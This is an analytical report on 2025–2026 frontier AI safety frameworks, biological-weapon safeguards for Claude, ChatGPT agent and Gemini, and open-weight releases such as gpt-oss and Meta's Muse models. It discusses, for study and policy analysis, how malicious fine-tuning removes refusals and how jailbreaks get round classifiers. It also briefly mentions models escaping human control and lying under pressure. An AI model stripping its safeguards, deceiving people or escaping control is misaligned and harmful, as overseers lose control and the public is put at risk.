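Total risk also depends on how attackers behave. Williams and colleagues point out that an attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may find it awkward to switch from a familiar chatbot to an open-weight model that needs its own hardware. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. For harms the user does not intend, such as bad medical advice, the argument is weaker still, because the number of victims grows with the number of people using a poorly protected model. And if each of two models independently had a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be almost 2 percent.

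Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which these clauses could lower standards. One careless release could lead several companies to relax their safeguards at once, so that the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. Standards could also slip unnoticed, through what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, which keeps its safeguards from falling to the rival's level, but that level still determines how far they can fall. The brief compares using such a clause to an airline asking a regulator for permission to cut its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

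It is unclear how often companies would use such a clause, and the brief gives no example of one doing so. Without the clause, companies might not all keep to a fixed standard. A company might abandon its framework under pressure, whereas a clause at least sets terms for departing from it. This defense is strongest for OpenAI's version, which requires disclosure, and weakest for a comparison that is already part of the threshold.

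### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic made a fuller case for taking rivals into account when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally".

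Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match them. "Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, far above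 the level at which a model might help someone make a known biological weapon.

This reverses the default in the old competitor clause. Under the 2025 text, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could show that a rival had behaved badly, so they stayed in place if it didn't know what rivals were doing. Under the new text, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and without that evidence it is free to continue. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. It says that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but this statement of intention is weaker than the earlier commitment.

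In return, the company offers more disclosure. It will publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. This answers part of GovAI's worry, since such a comparison could no longer lower standards unnoticed, but the comparison remains just as hard to get right.

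Anthropic also sets public goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments. One was to build an internal method that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Such a goal can improve a safeguard without determining whether a model may be released.

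The thresholds changed as well. The lower biology threshold still concerns people with a basic technical background, but it now covers only chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and no longer mentions nuclear or radiological ones. The higher threshold used to concern moderately resourced state programs. It now covers models that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could help it design and deploy a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The baseline is the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic still has no threshold for cyberattacks.

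Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that even a detailed definition can be hard to apply. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing and better algorithms, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

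In November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR, which had seen extensive private data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. The day before it told regulators, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the definition covers expected as well as observed progress. But this makes the threshold an awkward basis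 for deciding whether to release a model, since the company can cross it without any particular model doing so.

Some critics think the rewrite conceded too much. Nathan Calvin included it in a list of complaints about Anthropic, along with the charge that the company had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had put the company at a disadvantage, including aggressively filtering biological requests and delaying Claude Mythos. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes chooses caution, but they cannot replace a rule, which is meant to let outsiders know in advance what the company will do when caution puts it at a disadvantage.

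### Closer in form, further apart in force

OpenAI has given itself more chances to stop a model, while Anthropic has removed its unconditional promise to stop. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before a model at the High level was deployed and security controls while it was being developed. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The added chances come from its 2026 safety reviews between stages of use and from tighter research controls after the Hugging Face incident.

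Both companies now pay more attention to models they have not released. Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. They must publish and follow a framework with thresholds, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. Because each company chooses its own thresholds, the law makes the frameworks more alike but does not bring the thresholds closer together.

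Google, Meta and xAI had not settled on common thresholds in the texts that METR compared in December 2025. Google's version 3.0 has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Meta's and xAI's frameworks lack. Meta sets no separate threshold for automated AI research and treats it as something that could strengthen a model's other abilities. For loss of control, xAI requires a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own knowledge under pressure. None of the other eleven companies sets a similar condition for release in the passages METR collected.

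The companies also differ more on what they will do once a model is too dangerous and they cannot fix it. In the 2025 texts, Meta promised to stop development and Microsoft to pause it, as did Anthropic for models whose weights it could not adequately secure. Anthropic now promises this only if its rivals are far enough behind or careful enough themselves. METR would probably still include Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development, because it counted whether a framework had such conditions, not how often they would apply.

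## Biological safeguards in 2025: three developers act on a risk they could not rule out

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with stronger protections against biological misuse. Their frameworks required such protections once a model crossed a threshold. None of the three had established that its model had crossed it, but their tests could not rule it out, so all three applied the protections as a precaution.

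### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's framework at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every earlier Claude model had needed only ASL-2, under which Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and defended its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required defenses against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon.

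Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test is below the threshold, but one that does well may be above or below it. A rule-in test has to show that a model has crossed the threshold, so it is much harder to build and usually involves an uplift trial. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

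In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, and every participant made critical mistakes. Anthropic had estimated that a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, and that a gain of five times would add significant risk. Opus 4's gain of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range.

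Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out the threshold. The margin of error supports this, since a gain of 2.8 times would have meant a score of 70 percent, and the Opus 4 average was uncertain by 13 points either way. The trial could hardly have confirmed that the model was over the threshold, though. With the internet group at 25 percent, a fivefold gain would have needed a score of 125 percent. (Anthropic's alternative limit, a raw gain of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means 80 percentage points.)

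The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, a score under 50 percent would have ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, and a score over 80 percent would have counted as evidence that it had. Opus 4 scored 83 and 72 percent. However, it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the limit of 27, and did slightly worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

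Anthropic concluded that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and applied ASL-3 as a provisional precaution. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, although that model's scores of 55 and 63.5 on the virology tasks were also too high to rule out the threshold. The decision therefore depended on a judgment about all the evidence rather than on any single score.

When Anthropic announced the new protections, it explained that its policy required the higher standard both for a model that reached a threshold and for one that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company decided to put ASL-3 in place when its newest model did not need it, because it expected that a later one might.

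Anthropic's main addition was Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of weapons material in real time. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty for jailbreaks, or ways of getting around a model's protections, and protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. Anthropic said it might loosen the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

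### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI announced its approach in June 2025, before it released the model. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach the High level and called it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. The company admitted that its assessments relied on assumptions that were hard to test.

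A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, operate a browser and run code. The company treated the launch as High, although its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for High.

The model outscored the 80th-percentile expert on questions about practical knowledge that is rarely written down, but did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found it about as good as OpenAI's earlier o3 on most tasks and better when the answer was scattered across obscure publications. It answered four of ten such questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison shows what the new model added but exaggerates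 its overall lead.

Seven outside experts thought the model could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They expected beginners to benefit less, since the model still gave incorrect details that could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars. They worried most about resourceful, persistent novices.

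OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model over it. OpenAI had treated a small gain as a reason to publish GPT-2, but in 2025 it treated one as a reason for caution, which makes more sense when the threshold has a fixed baseline.

OpenAI also gave novices two hour-long quizzes about producing biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without. For one biological agent, the average score was 50.5 percent with the model and 44.7 percent without it. For the other, it was 36.9 percent with the model and 37.8 percent without it. The participants used a version of the product with its safeguards in place, so the small differences may reflect those safeguards rather than a model below the threshold.

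Those safeguards came in layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on topics with both harmless and harmful uses. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, which classified whether each answer was safe to show the user. On deliberately difficult examples, this second model missed about one in six answers it should have caught. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on many requests, and OpenAI patched them.

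*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High even without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical commentary on the system card, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own security standard for High models. This omission matters because anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filters.

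### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google sets two levels for each danger it tracks. At the upper one, the critical capability level, a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without protections. The lower one, the alert threshold, marks when a model is getting close to the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated August 1, reported that this reasoning model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had also reached the critical level, and that it needed further study to decide.

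Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google reported. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently get a user past every major obstacle. Fifteen experts, seven of them from outside the company, then worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that at some stages the model would help substantially more than web searches. Google based its finding mainly on this estimate and the model's general ability. Other outside testers had only interim results when the model came out.

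Google added filters, limits on how quickly people could use the model, and monitoring. Human reviewers checked suspicious conversations and could have accounts disabled. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the argument that these measures were sufficient. Google did not announce new security for the weights because it considered that its existing security met the standard for the critical level. Anthropic had tightened its security in the same situation. The two companies agreed that doubt should lead to action but differed on what the action should include.

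### Doubt as a trigger

All three companies thought their models were close to a threshold, could not show that they were below it, and added protections. This is reasonable if missing a real danger would do much more harm than a false alarm. Suppose the new filters cost $10 million and would prevent $100 million in expected harm if the model is over the threshold. The filters are then worth their cost if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the model is over the threshold, so the company can justify adding them even if it thinks the model is probably below it.

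If the company instead had to withhold the model, at a cost of $2 billion in lost revenue and lost benefits to users, the same $100 million would not justify doing so even if the model were certainly over the threshold. None of the three companies had to withhold its model, because each could sell access with the filters running on its own servers. A developer that wants to publish weights can't rely on such filters, so acting on mere doubt may mean not publishing at all. The 2025 decisions are good evidence that companies will act on doubt when doing so is fairly cheap, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if it meant giving up a release.

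Requiring developers to show that a model is safe also gives them a reason to test well. If a company had to add safeguards only after someone showed that its model was dangerous, weak tests would save it money. Under the rule the three companies followed, a company with weak tests can't show that its model is safe, so it has to pay for protections it might not need. But nobody can rule out a danger completely, so each company still has to decide how much doubt is enough to require safeguards, and none of the three stated a probability.

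### Shared tests and advisers

Their evidence overlapped considerably.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | Used | Used | Used, in an early version |
| LAB-Bench, a test of laboratory knowledge | Used | Used in part, without multiple choice | Used |
| People compared with and without the model | Planning trial, safeguards off | Quizzes, safeguards on | None reported |
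| Outside biology experts | Deloitte, SecureBio, Signature Science and others | SecureBio, Signature Science, Gryphon Scientific and others | Seven in the attack scenarios, not named |

Anthropic noted that major developers shared the SecureBio virology test through the Frontier Model Forum. By mid-2025 the test could no longer separate models near the threshold from models below it. Even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, outscored the average expert. So did every model in OpenAI's comparison, including the older GPT-4o.

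The three companies had also talked to each other before adopting similar thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), published on May 12, found that six members' biological thresholds were slight variations on the idea of a model giving significant help to people with limited expertise. It drew on discussions among the member companies and outside specialists, and described an "emerging consensus". It also acknowledged that nobody had defined "significant", and that it was unclear what combination of evidence would show that a model had crossed the threshold. The three companies therefore had to apply their thresholds without an agreed standard of proof.

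The three developers' threat models differed in some respects. OpenAI built its detailed scenario around a known respiratory virus and prepared for experts as well as novices, while Google kept its scenarios secret. But all three assumed that an attacker would need a long series of exchanges with the model. OpenAI expected weeks or months of persistent attempts, and Google expected many interactions, which would give it more chances to detect misuse. Anthropic designed its filters to block help with long, multi-step projects, not to withhold single, commonly available facts. If a few short answers could supply what an attacker lacked, all three companies' defenses would be weaker than the companies thought.

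The three developers also relied mostly on written tests and expert opinion. If success on written tests is a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory, all three could have made the same mistake.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues examined that question in a randomized trial during the same summer, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All the participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The participants received no biology teaching and had to work out how to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, tasks that together stand in for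 making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent), though this too could have been chance. They also tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

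Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis, not planned in advance, that combined evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that a model would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A model could therefore modestly reduce a novice's chance of success, leave it unchanged, or more than double it.

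These results do not refute the precaution. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also warned against treating the result as a worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker might practice more or build better tools. The companies also had to decide before the results existed, so they can't be faulted for not knowing them.

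The trial also does not confirm that the models had crossed the threshold. It found no clear increase in the number of people who finished, and its tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The top of the interval, 2.62, is slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable, but the figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic compared scores for a whole written plan, while Hong and colleagues estimated success at one task. If a model made success at each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, it would make success at all three 2.9 times as likely. The researchers' estimate for the three-task sequence was only 1.32 times.

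The trial does weaken the evidence the companies relied on. Models that beat experts on written virology questions gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory, so high scores on those questions should count for less. Anthropic had accepted in May that written trials were much weaker proxies for real attacks, and had funded longer studies of practical skill. The trial received money from the Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.

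### Later models

Laboratory evidence arrives more slowly than new models. Participants in the trial finished work on August 22, 2025, and the results came out on February 18, 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the trial ended. As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence, and it described the decision in almost the same words.

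By the time the trial results appeared, Anthropic's doubt concerned its higher threshold, which was then for models that could help state weapons programs. In May 2025 the company had judged Opus 4 to be far from that threshold, but it could not confidently rule out such help from Opus 4.6. Anthropic now describes the higher threshold as the ability to replace a scarce specialist. A trial with novices cannot test for either ability.

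## Open weights at OpenAI and Meta: gpt-oss and the Muse models

In mid-2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could respond to doubt about biological misuse by adding filters, because their models ran on servers they controlled. OpenAI gave up that control over two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, when it published their weights in August 2025. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it kept a new model, Muse Spark, closed. Later that year it published the weights of two related models. Both companies accept that people who download a model can retrain it, but they did not always act on this in the same way.

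### Testing the model an attacker could make

Developers of open models had usually estimated harm by reporting how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that refusal rates describe only the model as released, which an attacker can modify. They therefore used what they call malicious fine-tuning to try to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as a capable attacker could, then tested the result.

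OpenAI imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, a way to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who cannot build a comparable model from scratch. It simulated this attacker using its own best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and its general ability remained intact. They then trained one version further in biology and another in hacking. They did not train it to automate AI research, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the High level and a little extra training was unlikely to get it there. OpenAI has not published the altered versions.

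Testing only the released version of gpt-oss would have missed its ability to answer questions about biological threats. On a set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company asked before release:

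- Could attackers fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the High level in biology and chemistry, or in cyber?
- Would publishing it significantly advance the biological abilities of open models?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability even after robust fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that, on most biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. It therefore answered no to both questions and published the weights.

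### The comparison with o3

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below High. If the altered model was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too.

| | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | The most capable in general |
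| SecureBio's biology tests | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Cyber tests | Worse on all of them | Not compared |

The cyber result was the clearer of the two. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Extra training barely helped, because gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Someone searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably alert the defenders.

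The biology result was much closer to the High threshold. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, although SecureBio had found it about as good as o3 on most tasks. The altered gpt-oss was also about as good as o3 on SecureBio's tests, yet OpenAI placed it below High. The two decisions are consistent, since ChatGPT agent clearly beat o3 at finding scattered information and gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests. But OpenAI had thought its models before ChatGPT agent were close to High, so matching o3 left little room for error. Some of the gpt-oss scores were uncertain by several points.

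OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss after release, so it had reason to want a wider safety margin than for ChatGPT agent. It applied the same High threshold to both and relied on the worst-case test for the extra caution.

Most attackers have less money and skill than OpenAI's training team, so the test result probably overstates what they could have done in August 2025. But people can keep improving a published model for years. If the cost of a given amount of training halved every year, a $4 million effort in 2025 would cost $250,000 in 2029, and better methods might also exist by then. Wallace and colleagues accept that they may have missed some of the model's ability even in 2025, because their training sets were small and their tools were simple.

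Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few protections that might survive publication of a model's weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological content and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, so the halving had protected very little. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may, for the same reason, gain little by training the model on more biology, though they also say restoring the filtered documents might improve it. More thorough filtering could work better, but this attempt gives no reason to rely on it.

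### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. The team compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological risk.

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for dangerous tasks but did not have the capacity to do the same to the others in the comparison. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, which is an error on the cautious side. But the comparison can't show which open model is best after fine-tuning, which an attacker choosing among them would want to know. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the differences they did not measure.

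The statement that another open model scored "at or near" gpt-oss on most tests does not mean that the same model did so each time. The altered gpt-oss was level with Kimi K2 on a test of practical knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on one about faulty laboratory procedures. A model can therefore have a close rival on every test and still be the best choice for someone who needs several abilities at once.

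One of the better tests also gives a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added almost nothing. Models may have seen the answers to older laboratory questions online, so OpenAI asked experts to write new questions about procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could look up. gpt-oss beat the other open models on these questions by more than chance would explain, both before and after the extra training. This is only one test, though, and answering such questions is not the same as making a weapon.

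Daniel Kang, METR and SecureBio gave OpenAI feedback on the work. After the release, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel raised a more basic objection in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They write that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible but is "based on a moving target", depends on the company's own framework and had no external oversight. They also report that people have since made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, which is what OpenAI had assumed in its worst-case test.

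The complaint about a moving target applies to OpenAI's comparison with other open models, but not to its High threshold, which has a fixed 2021 baseline. A fixed threshold limits risk creep, which is why Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. The complaint about oversight is harder to answer, because OpenAI's own advisers decided that the model was below a threshold OpenAI had written, using tests OpenAI had mostly chosen.

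OpenAI did not explain what it would do if the questions had different answers. Suppose a new model could reach High after retraining, but an equally dangerous one was already free to download. The first answer would count against publishing the new model and the second in favor. OpenAI did not have to make this choice for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected the problem to arise soon, because they thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

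### Meta rewrites its framework

Meta's original Frontier AI Framework committed the company to a stricter-sounding rule. Meta (2025) said it intended to keep publishing its models openly, but it wrote "Do not release" for models at the High level, meaning those that give significant help toward a catastrophic attack.

Meta replaced this text with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on April 7, 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The new framework makes several changes that affect a release.

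| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for High | The model gives significant help toward an attack | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to an attack |
| Response to High | "Do not release", and reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Response to Critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
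| A harm is in scope if it is impossible with | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, leaving out general-purpose AI |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

The new responses are weaker, at least on paper. The change at the High level may be small in practice, because under the 2025 text Meta was also supposed to reduce the risk to moderate, and could then release the model. The change at the Critical level matters more. Meta had promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. It may now continue if it judges that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

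Other changes make the framework stricter. A model still in development can now reach Critical by contributing substantially to an attack, even if the attack would be possible without the model. The 2025 text excluded attacks that people could already carry out with another company's model, because it did not count them as new harms. The 2026 text includes such attacks, however many models could help with them. Meta's baseline therefore no longer rises with each rival's release and is now fixed, much like Google's.

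Meta's framework still leaves some room for comparison with rivals. Meta defines a substantial contribution as "a material factor" in the outcome. If five open models could give an attacker the same help, Meta could argue that a sixth is not a material factor. The framework does not settle this, but it requires Meta to publish results for comparable models alongside its own.

Meta's rule for open weights closely resembles what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it will train the model further in dangerous fields to estimate the most the model could do. The model's protections must also withstand attackers who can retrain it, whereas for a closed model Meta considers only people who try to trick the model through the ordinary interface.

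Meta does not say how an open model could meet that standard. Its one numerical example for biology requires the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40 percent of the time under typical attacks. As with xAI's refusal test, a high score is weak evidence that an open model is safe, and Meta sets no minimum score for refusals after retraining.

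### Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark in its Meta AI app and website. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, concluded that without protections the model was High risk for chemical and biological weapons. As with the closed models of 2025, this conclusion rested on uncertainty, because Meta could not rule out that the unprotected model would contribute substantially to an attack.

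Muse Spark scored 49.7 percent on SecureBio's virology questions, well above the expert baseline. Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model with published weights, scored 26.1 percent, and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, scored 41.6 percent. Meta regarded such tests as limited evidence because the same knowledge is useful for ordinary research. It therefore worked with the consultancy Faculty on 44 tasks that would otherwise hold an attacker back. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task, and Meta counted an answer as at least possibly useful to an attacker if it earned half the points. Meta compared a version of Muse Spark without safety training to three unnamed open models.

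| Share of tasks with a possibly useful answer | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical (15 tasks) | 67% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Biological (16 tasks) | 50% | 56% | 25% | 29% |
| Planning and carrying out an attack (13 tasks) | 92% | 92% | 62% | 33% |

Model A did about as well as Muse Spark, finishing one task ahead in biology, two behind in chemistry and level on the rest. These differences are too small to rank the two, and Model A also graded all the answers, which could have biased the scores in its favor. Meta ran the tests without web access or other tools and describes the results as a lower bound. Experts also disagreed about what score would show that a model could help an attacker in real life.

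The results show the conflict that gpt-oss had avoided. Muse Spark was High risk without its protections, which counts against publishing the weights. But people could already download a model that did about as well on Meta's most dangerous tasks, so publication might have added little risk, which was the concern of OpenAI's second question. A company that looked only at marginal risk could have published Muse Spark, while one with a fixed threshold would have had to withhold it or find a protection that users couldn't remove.

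Meta kept the weights private and reduced the risk by adding refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behavior over long periods. The protected model refused 98 percent of BioTIER requests. None of these protections would be reliable on a downloaded copy.

There was thus a good safety reason not to publish Muse Spark's weights, but the test results were probably not why Meta kept them closed. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". Its framework calls for that kind of test whenever it considers publishing weights, which suggests that it was not considering publication when it ran the tests. In its report, Meta explains why it thought it could deploy a closed model, but does not describe the safety team rejecting a proposal to open it.

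Press reports give more than one motive. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to eventually release open versions of its new models. According to its sources, Meta first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and make sure the open versions did not add new levels of safety risk. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* pointed to Meta's enormous spending on AI, which would have to start paying for itself. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark as primarily an in-house tool "at least for the moment".

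### The open Muse models

Meta returned to open weights on August 10, 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, as eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported. Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark. Unlike the Llama licenses, its license has no list of forbidden uses, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*.

It is unclear whether Meta's framework covers Glimmer. The framework applies to models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or are likely to match one that Meta has already judged dangerous without protections. A small model derived from Muse Spark might meet neither condition, in which case Meta could publish it without the fine-tuning test or a safety report, even though it could have inherited some of Muse Spark's knowledge of biology.

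Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October, is a more serious test of the rule. According to the news site Arab 48 (2026), it has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each piece of text. Meta adapted it to run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so people can use it without renting a data center or letting any company see their requests. It builds on Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the model that Meta judged High risk in April. Arab 48 also relays a SiliconANGLE report that Meta gave it further safety training for use outside the company's controls.

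That training is the main reported safety difference between the closed and open versions. It may well stop a casual user from getting dangerous help. Whether it would stop a determined one depends on how well it holds up under retraining, and retraining removed the refusals from gpt-oss. If Muse Spark 1.2 was at least as capable in biology as the April model, Meta needed some other reason to think the open version's risk was moderate or lower.

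One possible explanation is that retraining failed to restore the abilities that worried Meta in April, perhaps because Meta had removed the relevant knowledge. Another is that Meta decided Muse Spark Open was not a material factor because similar models were already available. In Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test on which Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, scored 85, but Muse Spark Open led on a test of choosing and using tools. Neither test measures help with weapons, so the results don't show whether either explanation is right.

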